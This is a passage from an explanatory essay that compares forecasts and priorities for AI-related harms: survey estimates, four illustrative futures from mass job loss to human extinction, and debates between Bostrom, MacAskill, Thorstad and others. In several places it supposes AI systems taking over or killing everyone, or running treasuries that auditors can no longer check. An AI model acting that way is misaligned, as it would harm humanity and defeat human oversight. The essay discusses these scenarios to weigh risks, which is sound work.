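This panel also seems less worried than the Delphi experts. It gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happened at all, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough estimate:

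0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

The Delphi experts put the probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030 at 21.5%, with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. Some of the gap may arise because the Delphi rubric also counted other kinds of harm and because some experts added up many small losses. Much of it could also come from differences in who answered, which is a good reason not to rely on one panel.

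To get a single figure from the table, a reader has to decide how likely rapid progress is. Someone who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely, and ignores everything between them, would get 6% by 2100. The evidence since the spring favours the faster scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI by the end of 2026 to complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability on METR's test. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

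In an older tournament, held in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 169 experts and superforecasters for accuracy and had them argue with each other. The median expert still put the chance of an AI catastrophe of the same size by 2100 at 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later compared their forecasts on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well, so their record gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

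Waiting until 2030 won't do much to show which group is right, because the experts put the chance of such a catastrophe by then at 0.35% and the superforecasters at 0.01%. If none happens, both forecasts will look right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks.

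None of these death-toll questions would cover Case B, in which nobody needs to die. They might also miss Case C if the regime kept its victims alive.

### Questions about the whole spread

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI comes closer to covering the full range. It asks AI researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better than people and to divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists editions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but the 2024 results had not been released as of October 2025.

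In the 2023 edition, 68% of the 2,778 researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Many researchers evidently took both ends of the range seriously, and answers to a question about extinction alone would not have shown this.

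The five answers still don't match the four cases. One researcher might call Case B on balance good because people are comfortable, and another might call it extremely bad because they can never leave it. Cases C and D would probably share the last category. The results also varied with the wording of the question, with between 38% and 51% of the researchers giving at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

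Newer surveys cover parts of the middle of the range. In spring 2026, 57.5% of LEAP's experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. These figures are shares of people, not estimates of how likely a good outcome is. Among the experts, 58% thought AI would make people better at making difficult decisions, while the public was split, with 37% expecting improvement and 39% expecting decline. About two-thirds of each group expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships.

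Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are currently classed as authoritarian. The panel's median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the other eight will also be classed as authoritarian by 2040. This is some evidence about the early stages of Case C, but a country that becomes authoritarian may become democratic again, and the question doesn't cover that possibility.

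### Writing down a full distribution

An average severity score can hide how likely the worst outcomes are. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* turns each Delphi distribution into an average by counting negligible harm as 1 and catastrophic harm as 5. On that scale, a risk that is certain to do substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm, even though a government should prepare for the two very differently.

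It is better to list the possible outcomes and give each a probability. The list needs a date, the outcomes must not overlap, and the probabilities must add up to 100%. Here is an example for the state of the world in 2100:

| Outcome in 2100 | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| Case A: little paid work, but people can change the arrangement | 30% |
| Case B: comfort, with no way ever to change who governs | 8% |
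| Case C: lasting repression, with most lives worse than no life | 2% |
| Case D: AI has caused human extinction | 5% |
| None of these | 55% |

These numbers are illustrative assumptions, not survey results, and the surveys above provide no basis for the Case A figure. The 55% for "None of these" covers more than good futures. It also includes a world that AI has hardly changed, a collapse from which people are still recovering, and extinction from some other cause.

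Large guesses become easier to examine if one breaks them into steps. Suppose there is a 40% chance that by 2100 people have survived but most can no longer earn a living by their work. If that happens, suppose there is a 75% chance that they can still change the arrangement, a 20% chance that they have lost this power but live comfortably, and a 5% chance that they live under lasting repression:

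Case A: 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%

Case B: 0.40 × 0.20 = 8%

Case C: 0.40 × 0.05 = 2%

A forecaster can now use new evidence to revise a specific estimate. Strong wage growth over the next decade would be a reason to lower the 40%. If auditors in several countries found that they could no longer check what AI-run treasuries were doing, a forecaster might raise the 20% to 40%. With the 5% for repression unchanged, Case B would rise to 16% and Case A would fall to 22%.

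When terms are vaguely defined, people who share this one set of beliefs can report very different probabilities. Someone who uses "existential catastrophe" for Cases C and D will report 7%. Someone who also includes Case B will report 15%. Someone who calls any lasting loss of economic power "disempowerment" will add Case A as well and report 45%.

In a February 2026 survey, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. One put extinction alone below 10% and thought that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind were left. So two people who both answered 25% could have been worried about quite different futures.

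Even a carefully worded question can be framed incorrectly. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after readers found an error in how it had framed a question that depended on the panel's own later opinion. Forecasters answering such a question are predicting what the panel will say, which may differ from what will happen.

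**Double counting** usually starts when a forecaster lists risks instead of outcomes. Using the same assumptions, a forecaster might write down mass loss of paid work at 40% (Cases A, B and C), permanent loss of political control at 10% (B and C), lasting repression at 2% (C) and extinction at 5% (D). Each number is correct, but they add up to 57%, while the chance of ending up in any of the four cases is 45%, because the list includes Case B twice and Case C three times. A forecaster can also double count a society that is in Case A in 2060 and in Case B by 2100, which should count once, as Case B.

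**Leaving out the middle** is harder to notice, because the probabilities still add up to 100%. A forecaster who considers only extinction (5%) and "none of these" (55%) might scale both up to fill the gap, giving about 8% for extinction and 92% for everything else. This overstates the chance of extinction and omits the 40% chance of futures in which people survive without much income, power or hope. Reporting "5% extinction, 95% survival" avoids the first error but not the second, because "survival" then covers both Case C and the best future anyone can imagine.

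It also helps to write a range beside each probability. A forecaster might accept anything from 20% to 40% for Case A, a factor of two. For Case C, the same person might accept anything from 0.2% to 4%, a factor of twenty, because there is little evidence about whether a regime could make itself permanent. The expected loss from Case C would then also vary twentyfold, even if everyone agreed on how bad it would be.

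## Comparing moderate harms with extinction

Two people can agree that Case A has a 30% chance and Case D a 5% chance, yet disagree about which is the greater concern because they differ on how bad each outcome would be. That judgment depends largely on how much weight they give to future people. Those who put extinction first usually give future people a great deal of weight.

### Why extinction might come first

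In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with a war that kills everyone. In a world of 8 billion, the smaller war leaves 80 million survivors, so the larger one kills only about 1% more people. But Parfit thought it many times worse, because the survivors' descendants might have flourished for billions of years. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad retells the comparison and mentions other losses that philosophers have pointed to: every family, nation and culture would end, people's projects would never be finished, and there would be no more art, science or music.

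Most people don't see extinction this way at first. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* cites a survey in which only 23% judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. How bad extinction seems therefore depends on what people think it would prevent. Someone who expects humanity to end up in Case B has less reason to agree with Parfit than someone who expects a golden age.

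*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many future lives could be at stake. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would prevent more than 10 trillion potential lives.

Bostrom argued that this makes safety more important than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, which is as bad as a 1-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction. Realistic policies might delay space settlement by only years or decades, so even a tiny increase in safety is worth the wait. Bostrom concluded that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".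 The later maxipok rule applies the same idea to anyone acting for the good of all.

The argument doesn't require utilitarianism. It also applies to people who value friendship, beauty or noble character, as long as they don't give one person's welfare less weight because many others are also happy, and don't heavily discount the future.

By this reasoning, a harm that people eventually correct hardly matters. If voters fix Case A after 40 years, it takes up one 25-millionth of a billion-year future. But maxipok covers every existential catastrophe, not just extinction, so it also applies to preventing a permanent Case C, and Case B if its losses are drastic enough.

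### When greater safety makes the future worse

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, accepts that the long-run future matters enormously but rejects maxipok. It splits the value of an action into two parts:

change in value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid one. P₁ and K₁ apply if someone takes the action, and P₀ and K₀ apply if they waste the time or money instead. The term before the plus sign is the action's "existential impact", the value it adds by making a catastrophe less likely. The other term is its "trajectory impact", the value it adds by improving the futures in which people avoid catastrophe.

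In the paper's main example, new bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth, and the chance that one of them does so this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero. But it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future without this government has a value of 1, the calculation is:

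(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

The government does more harm than good, but someone following maxipok would still form it, because a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe. If the risk of extinction were above 5%, the government would be worth forming.

The result also depends on the loss being permanent. If the government fell after a million years of a billion-year future, the loss would shrink from 0.05 to 0.00005, far less than the 0.01 gained in safety. So the example is a good reason to worry about permanent moderate harms, but not temporary ones.

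Defenders of maxipok can reply that it is only a rule of thumb, which a single exception doesn't refute. Critics would have to show that exceptions are common in real decisions, and offer a better usable rule. Rival countries might also find it much easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which institutions should last for ever. These points are a good defence of maxipok as a practical guide, but they don't show that permanent moderate harms are unimportant.

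### Are all surviving futures about equally good?

Trajectory impact would be negligible if futures came in only two kinds, nearly worthless and nearly as good as possible. Forethought calls this assumption "Dichotomy". If it is true, people can improve the long-run future only by making the good kind more likely. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. The paper considers three reasons to believe that scenarios divide this way.

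Once a society is decent enough, it might keep improving until it is close to ideal. But an immortal dictator could learn what was good and not care, or could avoid hearing the arguments for fear of being persuaded.

An economic version of this defence relies on people becoming extremely rich. A hundredth house adds almost nothing to its owner's comfort, whereas money spent on helping others keeps doing good. People with even a slight wish to do good might therefore spend nearly everything on it. However, some selfish desires have no such limit. A person might want to collect star systems, and if many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Generous people can also be wrong about what is good, and might fill the galaxy with temples to their god.

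Another possibility is that value has a ceiling and most surviving societies would come close to it. A restored Earth might hold 100 billion people who are free, very happy and at peace. Hardly anyone would swap that world for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Such a world therefore seems to have much of the value that any world could have.

Misery doesn't seem to have a similar limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If so, terrible futures could vary enormously in value, which contradicts Dichotomy. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If good has a low limit and bad has none, even a minuscule chance that someone would use all those systems to produce misery could outweigh everything good about survival. The best policy might then be to promote extinction, which is the opposite of maxipok.

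The remaining defence is that the best use of resources might be more than a thousand times better than nearly all other likely uses. A civilisation that used its resources differently would then achieve almost nothing by comparison. Some people report extraordinarily intense experiences. Bertrand Russell, for example, wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. But people's perceptions of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasure follows the same pattern. Forethought remains agnostic, which seems right because nobody knows what minds very different from ours could experience.

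Even if the best uses are that much better, different groups could divide the universe between them. If groups holding 30% of the settled stars use them in the best way and the others waste theirs, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one. Raising that share to 31% before settlement began would add value without preventing any catastrophe. This is Forethought's strongest argument, but it works best if there are few groups. If there were millions, their good and bad choices might average out to about the same total in every future, and it would be hard for anyone alive now to change that average.

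The paper's other general argument is based on uncertainty. Someone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should average over both possibilities, and that average includes plenty of futures in the middle. This argument could fail if far more were at stake in the worlds where Dichotomy holds, because those worlds would then dominate the calculation. Forethought replies that anyone who reasons this way must give even more weight to theories with even higher stakes, and so on without limit, until the most extreme theories determine the result.

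Together, these arguments make strict Dichotomy hard to believe. They don't rule out a weaker claim, that most ways of permanently locking in a worse future would destroy over 90% of the future's value. Such losses would themselves be existential catastrophes, so maxipok would already cover them. For example, if people's permanent loss of control in Case B destroys 95% of the future's potential value, we should prevent it under maxipok. If it destroys 20%, the loss doesn't count under maxipok, and Forethought's criticism applies.

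One could also defend maxipok by arguing that the effects of everything short of an existential catastrophe eventually fade. Forethought replies that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and that maxipok wouldn't follow even if the effects did fade. If even world dictatorships fade, all we can protect is the survival of some civilisation that began with humans, and that would include an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. On that view, Case D might not count as a catastrophe.

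### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses a simpler model to compare the two goals:

expected value of the future = surviving × flourishing

"Surviving" is the probability that humanity avoids losing nearly all the value of its future this century. "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if it does, as a percentage of the best feasible future. MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for surviving and 10% for flourishing, which give an expected value of 8%. Two very different achievements would each raise that to 10%:

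1.0 × 10% = 10%

0.8 × 12.5% = 10%

Eliminating the entire 20% risk of catastrophe would therefore be worth the same as raising flourishing by 2.5 percentage points. If people could make flourishing perfect instead, the expected value would rise from 8% to 80%. That gain of 72 points is 36 times the 2-point gain from making survival certain.

These results depend on the low figure for flourishing. If it were 90%, making survival certain would add 18 points and making the future perfect 8. Someone who thinks a peaceful world of happy people is close to the best possible one should therefore put survival first. The model also doesn't show that Case A deserves much attention for its own sake, since a few decades of hardship would barely change the average quality of a very long future.

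MacAskill adds that a world that needs saving from catastrophe may have a less valuable future. For example, our world might be well run or badly run, with equal probability. In the well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and flourishing is 19%. In the badly run one, the risk is 38% and flourishing is 1%. Anyone who has just prevented a catastrophe can be 95% sure that they live in the badly run world, so they should expect flourishing of only 1.9%, down from 10% before. But risk and flourishing could also rise together. If a given amount of computing is more powerful than people expect, an AI takeover is more likely, but so is an extremely good future if people prevent the takeover.

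The strongest objection, as MacAskill accepts, is that flourishing may be much harder to influence than extinction risk. A single company or foundation can pay for alignment research or stockpile protective equipment, whereas good rules for dividing up outer space or protecting digital minds would probably require international agreement. Most people don't want to die, so clearer evidence of danger could lead them to put much more money and effort into preventing it, but few people worry about moral mistakes that society might make in a thousand years. New fields also take years to produce results, and superintelligent AI might arrive first, a concern that AI progress since 2025 has made more pressing.

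*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply on the EA Forum, expresses doubt that anyone can predict the effects of such work. A space treaty signed now might be worse than one written later with the help of superintelligent AI. Even protecting democracy could backfire if it led to a rush into space.

MacAskill answers that work on AI takeover once looked just as hopeless. There was little to fund and almost nowhere to work until early research clarified the problem and people founded organisations to tackle it. People can also start with present-day versions of later problems, such as which values to give current AI models or who owns the minerals in an asteroid. This is a fair reply to the claim that nothing can be done, but it doesn't address the worry that well-meant action could make things worse.

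MacAskill roughly estimates that the shortfall in flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as the risk to survival, 10 to 100 times as neglected, and 10 to 100 times as hard to influence. If neglect and difficulty cancel out, as he suggests, work on flourishing should be about 100 times as valuable. Yet *Better Futures* concludes only that the two are "in the same ballpark". The EA Forum reply similarly argues that MacAskill understates how far his reasoning could go. Given his estimates of scale and neglect, work on the two would be equally valuable only if flourishing were 1,000 to 10,000 times as hard to influence as survival. Nobody can rule that out, so the conclusion that the two are comparable is more credible than his estimates.

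### Expected losses for the four cases

This table combines severity and probability for Cases A to D. Every input is an assumption chosen for illustration. The probabilities are the earlier ones for the state of the world in 2100, and a loss of 1 is as bad as extinction.

| | Assumed probability | Assumed loss, long-run view | Expected loss | Assumed loss, counting only people now alive | Expected loss |
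|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 30% | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Case B | 8% | 0.6 | 0.048 | 0.15 | 0.012 |
| Case C | 2% | 1.5 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| Case D | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

On the long-run view, extinction ranks first and Case B is a close second. Case A ranks last by a wide margin, although it is the most likely of the four. If we count only people now alive, Case A ranks first and Case B last. The ranking changes because the two views treat time differently. The probabilities are the same in both calculations, and so are the losses for Cases C and D.

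Case A is a large loss to someone who spends the rest of their life in it, but a tiny part of a very long future if voters eventually fix it. Case B is a fairly small loss for people alive today because of its comforts, but a large one on the long-run view, which also counts every later generation that can't change how it is governed. Case C has a loss above 1 on both views because most people in it live lives worse than no life.

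The figures can be compared within each view but not between them, because a loss of 1 covers the whole future of humanity on the long-run view and only the remaining lives of people now alive on the second view. The second view also assumes that each future begins early enough to affect these people for much of their lives, since even a baby born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100.

The long-run calculation treats Case A as temporary, but some societies in Case A could later lose the power to change their situation. If one in ten Case A futures becomes Case B after 2100, the expected loss is:

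0.30 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.021

That is seven times the original figure, and nearly all the increase comes from what Case A might turn into. If about 27% of Case A futures became Case B, Case A would have the same expected loss as extinction. Someone who takes the long view therefore has good reason to care about a moderate harm that could become permanent, even if they care little about the harm itself.

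Small changes to the assumptions can also reorder the list. Raising the probability of Case B from 8% to 9% would put it above extinction on the long-run view. A forecaster who considers any probability from 0.2% to 4% plausible for Case C gets an expected loss from 0.003 to 0.06, so Case C could tie with Case A for last place or rank first.

The 0.6 for Case B is particularly open to dispute. Someone who rates life there at 70, compared with a hoped-for 75, would put the loss at about 0.07, which cuts the expected loss to about 0.005. The table shows which assumptions a person's priorities depend on, but it can't establish what those priorities should be.

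### If only people now alive count

Some people care about making existing people happy but see no moral gain in creating more happy people. For them, extinction is bad mainly because it kills everyone alive. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that it would shorten roughly 6 billion lives by an average of about 40 years. This would be a disaster on a similar scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not take priority over everything else. On this view, Case A can receive more attention.

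Bostrom's conclusion changes if people now alive might benefit from radically longer lives. Each of them would then lose far more in an extinction, but also far more by dying of old age before the technology arrived. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the sake of people now alive. So a person who counts only the living might worry less about extinction than the table suggests, and be less willing to delay AI to protect jobs.

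In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic expects people to cite the paper in support of faster development, even though its calculations leave out nearly all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the paper deliberately studies one strand of ethics, which might be part of a more plausible and complex view. This limits what the paper can support, since someone who gives even modest weight to future generations has a strong reason to wait for safer technology.

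### How long a future is at stake?

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that more happy lives make the world better, but doubts that reducing extinction risk is as valuable as Bostrom thinks. The simplest model in *High risk, low reward* gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

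Now suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. A world that survives it has an expected value of v ÷ r, counting this century and everything after it. The gain is therefore:

(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

In this model, eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value, because humanity would face the same danger again in the next. Halving the risk would gain half as much, whether it starts at 20% or 2%. Reducing the risk by a given fraction is therefore equally valuable at any starting level, although many people assume it is more valuable when the risk of extinction is higher.

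If later centuries are better or more populous than this one, reducing this century's risk gains more, but a high risk in each century still limits the gain. For example, suppose a century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries from now. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 50,000 times as much as this century if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 times as much if it is 20%.

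The best way to defend Bostrom's conclusion is to argue that the danger is temporary. If a risk of 20% per century lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the danger lasts for ten centuries, the same reduction is worth only 2.8 centuries. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. They should do all they can to survive if the danger lasts only a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, so it makes more sense to enjoy the time they have.

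Thorstad is sceptical that the danger will soon pass. People may become wiser, but probably not enough to reduce risk that much. Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but a superintelligent AI that controlled Earth could presumably reach Mars too. Thorstad doesn't assess whether AI itself could end the danger by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk. This is a major gap where AI is concerned, because such an authority might make extinction very unlikely by creating something like Case B.

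A shorter future also changes how moderate harms compare with extinction. A Case A that lasts 40 years takes up a tenth of a future worth 400 years, but only 1/2,500 of a future worth 100,000 years. If Thorstad is right, the long-run view moves somewhat closer to the view that counts only the living, and a permanent Case B becomes less bad because it wouldn't last as long.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies the same reasoning to one of Bostrom's best-known calculations. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save the equivalent of 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this treats the risk over the whole billion years as though we could reduce it all at once. Even a one-in-100-million chance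 of surviving that long requires the risk in each century to stay below about two in a million. Yet many people who make such arguments put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

Preventing one danger is also worth less when others remain. Thorstad re-examines an estimate that a $250 billion programme against biological threats would cost between 13 cents and $5 for each year of life it saved. Allowing for a total extinction risk of 20% per century raises the cost to between $50 and $200. Thorstad puts the equivalent cost for the best global health programmes at about $100. On these figures, preventing extinction may still be a good use of money, but it isn't overwhelmingly better than helping people now.

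### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments could have good reason to spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if Thorstad is right. Shulman and Thornley reach this conclusion with the same method that American agencies use to evaluate rules on road safety and pollution.

They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the government's range, this benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a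 year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. The package would be worth $517 billion to them alone, so the case for it doesn't depend on unborn generations. The assumed 0.1 points is Shulman and Thornley's judgement rather than a measurement. They think 0.5 would be more accurate, but the package would fail their basic test if the true figure were below about 0.06.

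They also argue that governments shouldn't act on Bostrom's reasoning directly, because it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk, which voters would reject. They expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to achieve most of the same reduction, because the most effective measures would already pass the test and additional ones would achieve less and less. Citizens who care about the distant future could pay a little more for it. A contribution of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion, enough to build extensive refuges from which survivors could restart civilisation.

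The same method could count the lost wages and insecurity of Case A, but it is poorly suited to Case B. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm in 100 years counts for about a nineteenth of the same harm today, and at 7% for less than an 800th. A permanent loss of political control would therefore look little worse than one that lasted a few decades. Citizens might still be willing to pay to protect their descendants' right to vote, and Shulman and Thornley would include such moral commitments in the calculation, but the result would depend on how well people understood the danger.

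### Rights, justice and duties to the living

All these calculations allow a large enough benefit to outweigh any harm, and many people reject that. They may think that the founders of Case B wrong its citizens by taking away their say in government, however comfortable the citizens are. Someone who believes this can conclude that people should prevent Case B without knowing whether the loss is 0.15 or 0.6.

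Justice is a similar reason to care about Case A. Suppose automation makes the owners of machines so much richer that total welfare rises. The accountant could still reasonably ask why some people should bear the losses while others receive the gains, especially if developers used the replaced workers' own work to train the machines. A calculation that only adds up welfare doesn't account for this complaint.

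Such views don't always give moderate harms priority over extinction. Some philosophers think that no number of small losses can outweigh a death or a life of torture. They would put Cases C and D ahead of Case A even if Case A affected billions more people. MacAskill also points out that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival. Even a parent who cares nothing for the distant future has an overwhelming reason to prevent an event that would kill their child.

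Duties to the living can also conflict with work on either kind of future. Thorstad mentions the view that pressing duties, such as making amends for past injustice, come before duties to improve the lives of people in the far future. A government that owes compensation to people it has mistreated can't refuse to pay just because the money would do more good in AI research. Some people also think it is wrong to take money from the fight against poverty or racial injustice for the sake of people who may never exist.

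People who care about rights still have to consider probabilities. Someone who believes that people have a right to govern themselves could reject Forethought's world government even if it removed a 1% risk of extinction and reduced the value of the future by only 0.5%. But few would reject it if the risk were 50%. Anyone who would accept it at 50% has to decide how much danger justifies overriding the right, and whether a government that took power in an emergency would ever give up that power.

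## Dividing attention and choosing measures

A foundation that can pay for ten more researchers needs to know how much harm they would prevent. The expected loss from each case doesn't measure this, because it covers the whole problem and ten people will deal with only a small part of it. The size of that part depends on how easy it is to make progress on the problem and how many people already work on it.

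The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours therefore looks for problems that are solvable and neglected as well as large, as it explains in *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*. Neglect matters because people tend to do the most useful work first. For example, the first few auditors of an AI-run treasury would find the obvious faults, so the thousandth would mostly repeat earlier checks.

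Suppose each doubling of the workforce removes another 2% of a problem's expected loss. The losses in this table are the earlier ones that count only people now alive, and the workforces are round guesses:

| | Expected loss | People already at work | Ten more people, as part of a doubling | Loss they remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.06 | 100,000 | 0.014% | 0.0000002 |
| Case D | 0.05 | 1,000 | 1.4% | 0.000014 |
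| Case B | 0.012 | 50 | 26% | 0.000063 |

Ten more researchers would achieve the most on Case B, which has the smallest expected loss of the three, and the least on Case A, which has the largest. This ranking assumes that all three problems respond equally well to effort. If doubling the effort on Case B removed only 0.4% of its loss, Case D would come first. Nobody has measured how much of the loss a doubling would remove in any of the three cases.

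Measures that address the same problem can also differ greatly in effectiveness. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of vegetarians and vegans has hardly changed in 20 years of campaigning for animals. A campaign that asked companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens cost about $85 million over ten years and kept around a billion hens out of cages. The foundation's choice of measure could therefore matter as much as its choice of case, but AI policy has no comparable record to learn from yet.

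### Who already works on these problems

Labour economists, trade unions, employment ministries and statistical offices work on job loss, but few people specialise in the slow loss of political control. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* counts "a few dozen people" working on the danger that AI will put nearly all power in a few hands, and even fewer working on it full time. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants for such work, worth $4 million.

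These counts may exaggerate the difference. Judges, election officials, competition lawyers and investigative reporters all restrain concentrated power, though few of them would describe their work as AI safety. 80,000 Hours accepts that much of what governments, courts and universities do helps in this way. Many of the people who work on job loss are preparing for ordinary unemployment, in which an accountant might retrain as an electrician, and not for an economy in which machines do both jobs.

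Preventing extinction also gets little attention. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on aligning and controlling AI, while philanthropists alone spend $6 billion to $10 billion a year on climate change. Someone who puts extinction first can fairly argue that 1,000 people is very few for a danger to everyone alive.

A problem may also be neglected because nobody knows what to do about it. In its profile of gradual disempowerment, 80,000 Hours says the best measures are unclear and mainly recommends more research. On concentrated power, it advises most people to keep the danger in mind rather than work on it directly, because clumsy efforts could backfire. Publicity might give ideas to people who want power, or start a scramble to seize it first. The post *New 80k problem profile* adds that people often target only one route to concentrated power, such as a deliberate power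 grab or a gradual loss of influence, though nobody knows which route matters most.

### Is resilience the most neglected defence?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) instead see the biggest gap in societal resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover. They want a broad set of defences against AI risks, with alignment as only one part, and call resilience "the most neglected component today". In the earlier cyberattack calculation, resilience keeps the chance of collapse after a successful attack at 10% instead of 30%.

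The missing quadrant comes from a chart that sorts people by whether they take seriously AI's potential to transform society and whether they take seriously the things that slow its effects. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people do both. Some expect superintelligent AI to overcome every obstacle, so they see little point in studying hospitals or courts. Others want to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that how fast it affects society will depend on people and organisations. This would leave time to strengthen institutions, which they say need serious reform.

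Kapoor and colleagues' view that resilience is neglected has some support. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. But the Carnegie Endowment, a long-established institute, published that paper, so serious people are already working on resilience. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year and that the OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion towards societal resilience. Some of that money may go to other aims, and searches don't make infrastructure safer. Still, "most neglected" is hard to establish without counting people and money, and Kapoor and colleagues made the claim while launching an organisation that will work on resilience.

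The value of resilience is harder to judge in Case D. Spare generators and trained staff help when an attack is limited and people can respond, but they would help much less against an AI system that could anticipate every response. Someone who expects such a system soon will prefer to spend the money on preventing it. Kapoor and colleagues would reply that capable AI will be widely available whatever happens, so a society that relies on controlling every model has no other protection if that control fails.

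### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who studied AI's existing harms, such as biased decisions about jobs and credit, objected that the letter drew attention away from those harms. *Nature* took the same side in an editorial that year, calling on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

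Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe this charge and the reverse one. Critics of extinction talk say that it diverts money, students and regulators from helping people whom AI is already hurting. They also suspect that AI companies like such talk because it makes their products seem powerful and leaves their current practices unchallenged. People worried about extinction say that their critics dismiss the danger without good arguments, and that fixing biased software could be pointless if AI might kill everyone.

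Bristow and colleagues regard the two camps as stereotypes that leave out most opinions. They attribute much of the quarrel to disagreement about how likely people are to build AI they can't control. Both sides think that competition and weak accountability cause harm, and they support many of the same rules, but that agreement doesn't settle who gets a grant.

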